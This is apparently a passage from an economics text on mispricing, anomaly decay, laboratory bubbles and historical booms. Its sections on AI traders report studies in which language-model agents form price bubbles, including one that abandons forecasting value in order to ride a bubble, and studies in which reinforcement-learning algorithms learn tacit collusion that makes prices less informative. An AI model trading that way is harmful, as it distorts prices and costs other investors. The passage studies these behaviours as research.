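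The discounts measured in 1998 and 2005 may be too large for the same reason, since at least the 2005 prices came from dealers rather than recorded trades. Even so, 5.1 per cent is a large discount for a fund that has borrowed several times its capital, and Lewis and colleagues agree that funds had to sell under stress. Their evidence lowers the estimated fire-sale discount and suggests that a seller can save a good deal of money if lenders wait even a few days.

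## Return statistics: how fast known anomalies fade

Twin shares and market crises are unusual, so they give little idea of how often ordinary shares are mispriced or how long the errors last. Records of share returns offer broader evidence because they cover thousands of companies over many decades. Economists have searched these records for anomalies, patterns that predict returns and that standard models of risk do not explain. Once a researcher publishes an anomaly, anyone can trade on it. If that trading corrects prices, the anomaly's returns should shrink, and economists can measure how far and how fast.

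### How economists measure an anomaly

To measure an anomaly's return, a researcher ranks all companies by a trait that investors could have observed at the time, such as how fast each company's assets grew in the previous year. On paper, she buys the fifth of companies with the slowest growth and shorts the fifth with the fastest, and she repeats the ranking every month or year. The anomaly's return is the first group's return minus the second's. If the slow growers gain 1.3 per cent in a month and the fast growers gain 0.7 per cent, the anomaly's return is 0.6 per cent. Market-wide moves mostly cancel out, as they do in quantitative equity funds.

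She then has to ask whether the result is luck. Suppose the return averages 0.58 per cent a month over 323 months, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The standard error of the average is 3/√323, or about 0.17 per cent, so the average is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. Researchers call this ratio the t-statistic and usually treat a value above about 2, in either direction, as significant. A useless trait passes that test about one time in 20, so someone who tries 100 useless traits can expect about five to pass. Even a pattern that is not luck may be a reward for some risk that the researcher's model leaves out, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

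### Before and after publication

To separate these explanations, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors, traits that earlier studies had linked to later returns. They split each predictor's history at the end of the original study's data and again at the study's publication, on average 56 months later.

If a predictor worked only by luck, its returns should vanish as soon as the original sample ends. If the returns are a reward for risk, they should continue after publication, because investors who learn about a risk still want to be paid for bearing it. If the returns come from mispricing, they should fall once traders read about the predictor.

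| Period | Average return per month | Decline from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so the declines they estimated differ slightly from those calculated from the averages.

Luck can account for at most the 26 per cent decline in returns before publication. Luck's true share is probably smaller, since some traders read drafts and act on them early. McLean and Pontiff attribute a further decline of 32 percentage points to trading prompted by publication. About 42 per cent of the original return remains after both declines. They could reject both the hypothesis that publication has no effect and the hypothesis that it eliminates the return.

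The gradual decline also suggests that luck plays a small role. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), returns are about 25 per cent lower three years after the original data end, 40 per cent lower after five years and 50 per cent lower after ten. A lucky result should disappear within months, not over a decade. On this account, luck explains only about half of the fall in the first three years, and the rest of the 50 per cent is a real fall in expected returns.

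### Did publication cause the decline?

McLean and Pontiff found signs that traders act on published research. Before publication, short sellers bet somewhat more heavily against the shares that a predictor marked as overpriced than against those it marked as underpriced, and this difference roughly tripled afterward. A predictor's returns also tended to move with those of other unpublished predictors until it was published, and then with those of published ones. That makes sense if the same funds trade on all the published predictors, as many quantitative funds seem to have done before their losses of August 2007.

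Unpublished return patterns faded about as much as published ones. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) combined 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios, without any theory of which ones should matter. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the same sample period. After the sample period ended, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original returns and the selected ratios kept 51 per cent.

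Luck alone does not explain the mined ratios' returns. When Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann sorted companies by the letters in their ticker symbols and kept the combinations that had worked, the later returns were about zero. Company accounts contain real information about future returns, and a crude search of them finds much of what academics found, including the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue many shares. Traders may therefore have discovered these patterns independently, or traded against the mined ratios while acting on similar published ones.

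The fall in anomaly returns may depend more on the period than on publication. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann took the 20 accounting items that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. On average, their returns were no lower from 1981 to 2004, but from 2005 to 2022 they were only 40 per cent as large as before 1981. In a separate test on the published predictors, most showed almost no further decline after their original samples ended, once the test allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004. By then, computers and the internet had made it much easier to analyse thousands of companies and trade their shares.

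McLean and Pontiff considered this possibility too. Using data that end in 2013, they removed whatever had affected all the predictors in a given month and still found that returns fell by 53 per cent after publication. The two results are hard to reconcile. Publication probably speeds up the correction, but cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds may have contributed as much.

Newer discoveries also seem to fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) measures the decline in the Sharpe ratio, or average return divided by volatility, of 72 anomalies. The decline was 5 percentage points larger for each year later that an anomaly was published. This could mean that arbitrageurs now respond faster, or that researchers have run out of real patterns and publish more patterns that arose by chance.

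Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found that returns fell reliably after publication only in the United States. Traders in Tokyo or Frankfurt can read the same journals, so information alone does not seem to be enough to make returns fade. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep markets separate, and that most anomalies are mispricing rather than products of data mining. This is plausible, but a decline is harder to detect in markets with fewer companies and shorter records, so returns may have fallen outside the United States too.

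### Is the return a reward for risk?

If anomalies reflected risk, learning about them should not make their returns fall. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann read the original studies of 199 predictors and found that their authors attributed 59 per cent to mispricing and only 18 per cent to risk, and took no clear position on the rest. Returns on the risk-based predictors fell by about 71 per cent after the original samples, compared with about 42 per cent for the others. Only 36 predictors were in the risk group, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the fall within the risk group almost certainly is not.

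This is fairly strong evidence against the particular risks that researchers proposed as explanations. It cannot rule out every explanation based on risk, because researchers may have identified the wrong risk, or the risk itself may have diminished. We would also expect returns to fade if spreading a risk across many shares was once expensive and later became cheap.

### Small companies and the replication dispute

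Economists also disagree about how many anomalies were real. In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang retested 452 of them and found that 35 per cent reached a t-statistic of 1.96. They limited the influence of the smallest companies, which make up about 60 per cent of American listings but only about 3 per cent of the market's value. Many of the original studies had given every share equal weight, so their results could come largely from companies too small for a big fund to trade.

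Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They put the replication rate at 82 per cent, according to Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*. Their Bayesian method starts by assuming that each anomaly earns nothing beyond a fair return for market risk, then revises that assumption as evidence comes in. It also uses evidence about each anomaly to assess related ones. When 100 anomalies are tested separately, there is good reason to distrust any single t-statistic of 2, but if ten different measures of cheapness all predict returns, each makes the others more believable. Jensen and colleagues found that the anomalies fall into 13 such groups and that most of them also work in data from 93 countries.

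Much of this dispute is about method, since researchers who copy the original procedures usually get similar numbers. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann started with 212 published predictors, whose t-statistics generally matched the originals, and dropped only five for having negligible returns. Most of the patterns are in the data, but whether they matter to investors depends largely on how much weight small companies should get.

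Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann ranked their 29,000 mined strategies each year by returns over the previous 30 years. The lowest-returning fifth, which an investor could exploit by reversing the trades, kept 83 per cent of its past return over the next year when every share had equal weight. When larger companies counted for more, it kept only 43 per cent of a past return that was already smaller. The most persistent pricing errors therefore affect a much smaller part of the market's value than a count of anomalies suggests.

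### Does costly trading preserve mispricing?

If arbitrageurs remove mispricing only when doing so is profitable, anomalies should survive best in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. McLean and Pontiff tested this by ranking shares on measures such as size, trading volume and idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share's volatility that a trader can't hedge by shorting the market or its industry.

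McLean and Pontiff's estimates imply that a predictor whose shares rank on average at the 60th percentile for idiosyncratic risk earned about 0.77 per cent a month before publication and 0.50 per cent after. The implied figures for a predictor whose shares average the 40th percentile are about 0.36 per cent before and 0.10 per cent after. Both returns fell by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, which was about a third of the riskier predictor's return and nearly three-quarters of the other's.

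The fall in returns, in percentage points, differed significantly only by trading volume, with predictors that used heavily traded shares losing more. On the other measures, shares that were costly to arbitrage had higher returns even before publication, perhaps because some traders already knew about the patterns and had exploited them where it was cheaper to do so. This is consistent with limits to arbitrage, but small and volatile companies differ from others in many ways, and some of the extra return could be a reward for risk.

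Cleaner evidence comes from an experiment in which the Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed restrictions on short selling for a group of American shares that it chose almost at random. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, found that 11 well-known anomalies became weaker among those shares during the experiment. Because the choice was nearly random, the selected companies are unlikely to have simply become less risky, so the easier short selling probably caused the change.

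Short selling corrects overpricing but not underpricing. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, tested the two separately. If idiosyncratic risk keeps arbitrageurs away, anomalies should be stronger among shares with more of it. They found strong support for this among overvalued shares but none among undervalued ones. The undervalued group included recent winners, shares with low prices relative to company accounts, and shares of companies that had just reported unexpectedly good earnings.

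The high returns on cheap shares are a serious objection to explaining every anomaly by limits to arbitrage. A trader who buys a cheap share avoids the costs and risks of selling short. Shleifer and Vishny's argument about impatient clients also applies to her, but it implies that volatile cheap shares should be the most mispriced, and Brav and colleagues did not find that. The high returns may be a reward for risk, or arbitrage may be limited by something that idiosyncratic risk does not measure.

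Surviving anomaly returns can come from shares that arbitrageurs trade heavily. Chen, Da and Huang (2018), in *Arbitrage Trading*, compared hedge funds' holdings of each share with short positions in it, after adjusting both for their normal levels. Across ten well-known anomalies, they found abnormal returns only among shares with heavy arbitrage trading. A simple ranking seems to pick up many correctly priced shares along with the mispriced ones, and hedge funds and short sellers can apparently often tell them apart. Part of the return that survives publication may therefore pay for the research this takes, much as Grossman and Stiglitz would predict.

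### What is left after trading costs

An investor who follows an anomaly has to keep trading as companies move up and down the anomaly's ranking, and these trades cost money. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, calculated the expected returns of 204 anomalies after subtracting the cost of crossing the bid–ask spread. They also allowed for the decline in returns after publication and for the cheaper, faster trading that began in the early 2000s. The average anomaly had an expected return of 0.04 per cent a month. The strongest had at most 0.10 per cent, and strategies that combined many anomalies had about 0.20 per cent.

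On $1 million of shares bought and $1 million shorted, a return of 0.04 per cent a month is $400. Chen and Velikov note that fees for borrowing shares average roughly 0.10 to 0.20 per cent a month, or $1,000 to $2,000 on the same position. Their 0.04 per cent figure does not subtract those fees or the effect of large orders on prices, so the average anomaly probably loses money. Published anomalies therefore offer little help in beating the American market, though its prices may still be wrong.

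### Patterns that machines find

Machine-learning systems can search for patterns too complicated for a researcher to specify in advance. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image-recognition model to compare charts of share prices and trading volume. For each share, the model takes a chart of the last 20 trading days and finds the 1,000 most similar charts from the past. The forecast is the average return over the five days that followed those charts.

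Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the model on data up to 2000 and tested it on 2001 to 2025. Buying the shares with the highest forecasts and shorting those with the lowest returned 85 per cent a year before costs, with all shares weighted equally. The return fell to 28 per cent when larger companies had more weight, with a cap on the very largest. The strategy returned 14 per cent a year in the fifth of shares that were easiest to arbitrage and 119 per cent in the hardest fifth, as judged by size, trading volume, borrowing fees and similar measures.

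The pattern seems to come from temporary selling pressure. In the week before the trade, shares with high forecasts had usually fallen relative to those with low forecasts, by an average of 5.4 per cent, and they regained about half of that over the next 20 trading days. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the price recovery after a fire sale.

The headline returns overstate what a trader could have earned. The equal-weighted strategy still returned 55 per cent a year after trading costs of 0.1 per cent for the largest companies and 0.2 per cent for the rest. But 0.2 per cent is probably too low for the shares that are hardest to trade, and no one could have run this strategy in 2001, because the image model did not exist. The result is therefore better evidence that prices contained errors than that traders passed up an obvious profit. If funds now adopt similar models, the returns should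 shrink, with the fastest decline among large companies.

### How fast and how completely prices correct

The link between rapid asset growth and poor returns shows how slowly markets can correct mispricing. A strategy that shorted fast-growing companies and bought slow-growing ones earned about 0.86 per cent a month between 1963 and 1980, according to Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann. Anyone with a database of company accounts could have found the pattern in 1980, yet the strategy earned just as much over the next 24 years. Its return then fell by about two-thirds. For most of the period after 1980, either very few people noticed the pattern or the cost of trading on it was too high.

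An anomaly's return depends on both the size of the pricing error and how fast it closes, so a smaller return does not necessarily mean that prices have moved closer to value. A return of 0.58 per cent a month could come from shares mispriced by 7 per cent that recover within a year, or from shares mispriced by 35 per cent that take five years. If the return later halves, the errors may be half as large, or just as large but take twice as long to close. Smaller errors are the more likely explanation because trading volume and short selling rise after publication, but return statistics alone cannot confirm this.

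## Experiments and simulations: bubbles among human and AI traders

Return statistics leave the size of pricing errors uncertain, but experimenters can measure it directly in every period of a laboratory market, because they set the asset's fundamental value. They also give traders the information to calculate that value. Risk aversion might lead traders to pay somewhat less than the fundamental value, but it gives them no reason to pay far more.

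### A share that everyone can value

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, designed the best-known market of this kind. Participants start with cash and shares and trade with one another for real money over 15 periods. At the end of each period, every share pays the same dividend, which in the standard version is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, each equally likely. The dividend averages 24 cents, and shares are worthless after the last one, so a share's value is 24 cents times the number of dividends left. It falls from $3.60 in the first period to $0.24 in the last.

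In 14 of 22 experiments, the price formed a bubble and then crashed. It typically started below $3.60, rose while the share's value fell, stayed high for several periods, and collapsed near the end. At the start of period 10, the six remaining dividends are worth a total of $1.44 on average. If the price is still $3, a buyer will probably lose money unless she can resell the share at a high price.

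In principle, nobody should count on reselling a share for more than it is worth. In period 15, the last, a share is worth 24 cents, so in period 14 nobody should pay more than 48 cents, and the same reasoning works back to the first period. But this reasoning requires each trader to trust the others to follow it. Someone who understands the dividends may still pay $3 if she expects another trader to pay $3.20 in the next period. This is the risk from other traders' opinions that De Long and colleagues described, and it arises here even though the share's value is public.

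Smith and colleagues also found that orders gave some warning of price changes. If buying and selling interest are balanced, the price should fall by 24 cents each period as one dividend drops out. In their data,

price change = −$0.24 + b × (bids minus offers in the previous period)

with b above zero. Prices therefore held up or rose while bids were plentiful, and a shortage of bids tended to come before a fall.

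Bubbles became less common as the traders gained experience. Smith and colleagues judged that prices settled near fundamental value early in only four of 26 experiments, all with experienced traders. Traders who were given the same facts about dividends still had different expectations about prices, but repeated trading seems to have eventually brought those expectations together.

Many economists have since used the design. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers. In *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, bubbles also appeared when the dividends came from a firm's profits instead of a lottery. The firm sold goods in a second laboratory market. A profit-maximizing robot ran the firm in some sessions, and a participant ran it in others.

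### Experience, short selling and confusion

Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore tested in *Bubbles and Experience* (2005) whether bubbles still form when only some traders are experienced. If they don't, bubbles in experiments with only inexperienced traders are a poor guide to such mixed markets. The researchers had groups of six trade in the same market three times, then replaced two or four of the traders with newcomers for a fourth round. Bubbles largely disappeared in that round, even when only two of the six traders were experienced. A minority of traders who have seen a crash can apparently prevent most bubbles, at least when the group is small and the market works exactly as it did before.

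Most of these experiments ban short selling, so a trader who thinks the price is too high can only sell what she owns. In *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (2006), Ernan Haruvy and Charles Noussair relaxed the ban. Prices fell, as predicted by Edward Miller's argument that assets are overpriced when pessimists cannot sell short, so the ban accounts for some of the overpricing. But prices still did not follow fundamental value, and they often dropped below it when the limits on short selling were loose.

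Another possibility is that participants misunderstand the asset, which, unlike most shares, loses a fifteenth of its initial value at regular intervals. Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl, in *Thar She Bursts* (2012), found that many participants expected the value to stay constant. Mispricing shrank considerably when the instructions described the asset as shares in a gold mine that would run out, instead of simply as shares. The economists also varied the supply of cash. They found that a falling value led to mispricing, which became overpricing when the traders' cash also grew relative to the value of the shares.

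Confusion therefore causes part of the effect, and perhaps much of it in the original design. The human bubbles in *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) are harder to attribute to a falling value, because the value in that experiment never changed.

### Language models in the same kind of market

Henning and colleagues compared 19 human markets with markets of AI agents. Each trader began with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, cash earned 5 per cent interest and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend is 5 per cent of 14, the same return as cash, so the fundamental value is 14 throughout. Interest alone would turn 100 units of cash into about 430 by the end, which left traders plenty of money to bid up four shares worth 56 in total.

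The average price across the human markets typically missed that value by about 21 units, judging by its mean squared error. When 20 copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded with one another, the typical error was about 0.7 units. OpenAI's GPT-4o did almost as well. Its much older GPT-3.5 did worst of the six models, with an error of about 5 and a price that kept rising. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the asset too low. When all six models traded together, the price stayed near value in two of three runs. The third run produced a bubble, though a smaller one than human markets usually produce.

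*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 14 in all, in a 20-period version of the experiment, with less reassuring results. When copies of DeepSeek V3 traded with each other, prices stayed very close to 14, but among copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the typical error was almost 11. The next version, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the asset almost perfectly, so testing one version of a model is a poor guide to how the next will trade.

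Ouyang and Sui asked the agents for price forecasts and found that they projected recent trends forward. An extra 10 per cent rise in the latest period added about 6 percentage points to the growth they expected over the next ten periods. The agents also tended to sell after a gain and hold after a loss, as many human investors do. During bubbles, they more often wrote that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to a later buyer. The agents' written plans predicted their orders, but another language model scored the reasoning for signs of speculation, so those scores are only a rough measure of the cause.

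Bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui used prompts that encouraged the agents to follow momentum, and shrank when the prompts discouraged it. The researchers suggest that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading agents. However, one of the stabilizing prompts told agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value, which was easy to do in the experiment because the value was 0.7 divided by 0.05. An agent trading a real company's shares would first have to work out what they were worth.

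### Forecasting what others will forecast

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which traders submit only forecasts. Six agents predict the next period's price for 50 periods, and a formula turns their average forecast into today's price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts come to the price, regardless of the asset's fundamental value.

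Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models and compared them with six human markets from a 2008 experiment. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. No forecast could exceed 1,000. The prices below follow from the overpricing they report for a selection of the models:

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 |
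| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0 of 6 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 |

Bubbles were most common among models of intermediate ability. Weak models could not extrapolate a price trend aggressively enough to start a bubble, while the strongest calculated the asset's value and kept trading at it. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it could reason at length before answering, but not when Saxena and colleagues turned that reasoning off. More reasoning can evidently destabilize a market before further improvement makes it more stable.

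The strong models did not reliably stabilize markets that they shared with others. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and ran the market 50 times. Bubbles appeared in about half the runs, some after a long calm. In another test, a single copy of Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. It first forecast 60, but earned less than accurate forecasts would have, and switched to predicting what the others would do. It then earned more than the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became sharper. When GPT-5 Mini took Gemini's place, it also switched, but it earned less and dampened the swings.

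Gemini 3 Flash behaves like an informed trader who rides a bubble because betting against it does not pay. Here, however, the experiment's rules guarantee that betting against the bubble does not pay, because agents never own or sell anything. An agent that correctly forecasts a value of 60 cannot sell at 600 and wait for the price to fall. The result therefore requires traders whose rewards depend on the next price, and it does not show how a well-funded arbitrageur who can wait would affect the same market.

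### Algorithms that learn not to compete

AI traders can also distort prices without creating bubbles. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In each period of their simulated market, a few speculators know what an asset will be worth when the period ends. They and some noise traders submit orders, and a market maker who sees only the total sets the price.

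When the asset is worth more than usual, competing speculators buy heavily, which pushes the price towards value and reduces everyone's profit. If they all bought less, they would earn more as a group, but each would then be tempted to buy more than the others. Dou and colleagues found that trading algorithms learned to buy less anyway, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. The more they colluded, the less informative the price was about value and the larger the mispricing became.

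How the algorithms collude depends on the market. When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news about the asset's value, the latest price is a fairly good sign of whether anyone has traded aggressively. The algorithms learn to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones, so a trader who abandons the collusion soon faces tougher competition. Dou and colleagues prove that such punishment cannot sustain collusion when noise trading is too heavy or too few investors ignore the news.

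In those markets, the algorithms still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what every action is worth and updates it after taking that action. Leaving aside effects on later periods, the rule is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α (alpha) is the weight on recent experience. Suppose α is 0.1, cautious trading always earns 10, and aggressive trading earns either 112 or −88, for an average of 12. An algorithm that starts with the correct estimate of 12 trades aggressively. One bad result cuts the estimate to 2, so the algorithm switches to caution and seldom gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake. One good result raises the estimate to 22, but the algorithm then keeps trading aggressively, and two losses in a row take the estimate down to about 1. Bad luck stops the learning and good luck does not. Each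 algorithm passes up a profit of its own, but all of them gain from the others' caution.

In both cases, collusion is stronger when there are fewer informed speculators. Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this helps collusion but is not essential, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. A firm with a better algorithm could exploit rivals that had wrongly learned to be cautious. Dou and colleagues reply that firms would hold back because their rivals would upgrade too, shrinking everyone's profits. That seems optimistic, especially if newcomers with no profits to protect can enter the market.

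Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. The objection matters for competition law, which looks for communication or shared intent, but it does not affect the finding that the behaviour makes prices less informative.

### The Invisible Handshake

The speculators in that model keep prices from reaching value, whether prices need to rise or fall. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which learning agents persistently push prices up. One agent, the taker, represents everyone who places orders and chooses how much to buy or sell. Another, the maker, represents everyone who fills those orders and chooses how strongly each trade moves the price. Both try to increase the market value of their cash and shares.

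Suppose the maker holds 60 shares, the taker holds 40, and the price is $10. The taker then buys 10 shares at $10.50, which becomes the new price. On paper, the maker is now $30 richer and the taker $20 richer, although the asset itself has not changed. In general, each agent's expected gain is the expected price change multiplied by the number of shares it held before the trade, so both benefit if the price rises.

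Now suppose that half of all trades are purchases that raise the price by 2 per cent and half are sales that lower it by 1 per cent. The average drift per trade is

½ ln(1.02) + ½ ln(0.99) ≈ 0.005

or about half a per cent, so the price would typically double relative to value after some 140 trades. Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning rules reaches a pattern of this kind in finite time, provided each update makes progress towards it on average. In their simulations, the agents moved towards a market in which purchases raise the price and sales hardly affect it.

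The result also requires the agents' combined shareholding to be positive. In a prediction market, every winning position has a matching losing one, so a price change makes one agent richer and another equally poorer. Without the shared incentive, the model predicts no overpricing. Economists could test for this difference with real trading data.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that one agent represents each side of the market. With thousands of separate owners, each could profit by selling at the inflated price before the others did. The model excludes short and borrowed positions on the grounds that they cancel out across the whole market, but this also excludes individual short sellers betting on a fall. Its asset never pays a dividend, so "value" means only the price the same news would have produced if trades had no effect. Foscari and colleagues do not expect real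 prices to rise without limit, and they leave markets with several makers and takers to future work.

### What small markets leave out

A laboratory market may have only six or twenty traders, and in most of these experiments nobody else can join and nobody can borrow or sell short, which makes overpricing easier to sustain. On a stock exchange, a fund can raise money to bet against a share trading at five times its value, subject to the borrowing costs and risks that kept Palm overpriced. But laboratory traders also have no clients who withdraw money after losses and no lenders who raise margins. The experiments show that bubbles can form without those pressures, but they cannot measure how much the pressures add to mispricing in a large market.

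Professional traders also differ from the participants in ways that could reduce or increase mispricing. They have more experience and more at stake, and those who keep losing money tend to leave. But nobody can tell them a company's future dividends, and market conditions rarely repeat as exactly as laboratory rounds do. New traders also keep entering large markets, so results from a fixed group that trades together three times may overstate how much experience steadies prices.

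The AI experiments have a further problem, because language models are trained on text that includes finance textbooks and accounts of such experiments. A model may price the asset at 14 because the exercise was in its training data, or produce a bubble because accounts of bubbles were. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this happened. They also note that commercial trading systems often use reinforcement learning or specially trained models instead of a prompted general-purpose language model, and that real markets mix AI traders with people, while theirs contained only AI.

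## Historical records: booms, crashes and who traded against them

Nobody knew what an internet company was worth in 1999, whereas experimenters know the value of the assets in their laboratory markets. Economists who study real booms therefore have to work from prices, dividends and, in a few cases, records of who bought and sold. Robert Shiller saw bubbles in this history and Eugene Fama did not, yet they shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Hansen.

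### Do share prices move too much?

Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981) treats a share price as a forecast. For each year since 1871, Shiller calculated what American shares would have been worth to someone who knew all the later dividends. If P* is this perfect-foresight value and P is the actual price, then

P* = P + forecast error.

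If investors forecast well, the forecast error is unrelated to the price P, since otherwise they could use the price to improve their forecasts. The variance of the perfect-foresight value P* is then the variance of P plus the variance of the error, so P should vary less than P*. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $80 or $120. An analyst whose information is right three times out of four should value it at $90 or $110, so her estimates vary half as widely as the outcomes.

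Shiller found the opposite. After he removed the long-run trend, the standard deviation of prices was 5 to 13 times that of the perfect-foresight values, depending on the share index.

Terry Marsh and Robert Merton replied in 1986 that managers keep dividends smooth, so dividends can look steady even when companies' prospects have changed a great deal. Shiller had also assumed that the fair return never changes, although even modest changes in it can cause large swings in price. Later tests that dealt better with smoothing still found that news about dividends explains only a small part of price movements, so the debate is now about why the return investors require keeps changing. Investors may have good reasons, such as a recession that makes them less willing to take risks, or their mood may have changed, and volatility alone cannot show which explanation is right.

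In his Nobel lecture, Fama defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, anyone who claims to have found a bubble must be able to forecast the fall.

### What happens after prices double

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, took up the challenge. They searched American records from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups. They counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by 40 per cent or more from any point in the next two years, and they repeated the exercise with higher and lower thresholds:

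| Minimum two-year rise, both in total and relative to the market | Run-ups | Share that crashed within two years | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

The chance of a crash within two years was 14 per cent over all industries and dates, and almost four times as high after a doubling. Volatile industries crash more often, but a run-up raised the risk even among equally volatile industries. In other countries, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 run-ups of 100 per cent or more. Half of them ended in a crash, compared with a normal rate of 24 per cent.

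An investor who bought after a doubling did about as well as the market on average. The 21 industries that crashed lagged the market by an average of 29 percentage points over two years, while the other 19 beat it by 31 points. Software shares, for example, rose another 128 per cent in the two years after they qualified as a run-up in August 1978. Even the industries that crashed first kept rising for another six months on average and gained 30 per cent. A 40 per cent fall from that peak would leave the price only 22 per cent below its level when the run-up first qualified.

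Short sellers can lose heavily during the delay. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999. A trader who shorted $100 of them then would have had a paper loss of $113 at their peak 17 months later. By March 2001 she would have had a gain of $32, but most of the impatient clients in Shleifer and Vishny's model would have withdrawn their money before then.

Some warning signs were visible during the run-ups. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, many companies had issued new shares, the newest companies had risen most, and the price rise had accelerated. These signs also predicted lower average returns, which is closer to the evidence Fama asked for. Heavy trading was not a useful sign, because it accompanied both the run-ups that lasted and those that crashed.

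Forty run-ups is a small sample, and they are not independent, since four belonged to the dot-com boom and another four to the boom of the late 1920s. Greenwood and colleagues also accept that a high crash risk does not by itself prove that prices were wrong, because investors may reasonably value a new industry highly until they learn something disappointing. But their results make it hard to argue that a boom gives no statistical warning of its end.

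### Paying for the chance to resell

An investor may pay more for a share than she thinks its dividends are worth if she expects to sell it to a more optimistic buyer later. Michael Harrison and David Kreps set out this idea in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (1978).

Suppose two large groups of investors both value a share at $100 today. They follow different sources of news, and each group thinks the other's source is worthless. In a year, each group's estimate will be either $120 or $80, with equal chances and independently of the other's. Nobody can sell short, and interest is zero. The more optimistic group will set next year's price, so it will be $120 unless both estimates have fallen. The expected price is

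¾ × $120 + ¼ × $80 = $110.

Both groups will therefore pay $110 today, although neither thinks the share is worth more than $100. In Edward Miller's account, which fitted Palm, the price reflects the opinions of optimists, but here it is higher than anyone's estimate. The extra $10 is the value of being able to resell, and it doubles if the estimates swing between $140 and $60 instead.

The groups will disagree half the time next year, and when they do, the shares will tend to move to the optimists. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong developed this link between overpricing and trading in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), where investors disagree because each group trusts its own information too much. In their model, trading is heavy and prices are volatile during a bubble, and a small tax on trades would greatly reduce trading but hardly shrink the bubble.

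### Waiting for others to sell

Resale explains why people with mistaken opinions overpay, but not why professionals who recognize the error would hold on to the shares. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier offered a reason in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, a share's price starts to grow faster than its value, and traders notice one after another, without knowing how many others noticed before them. The price collapses only once enough of them have sold.

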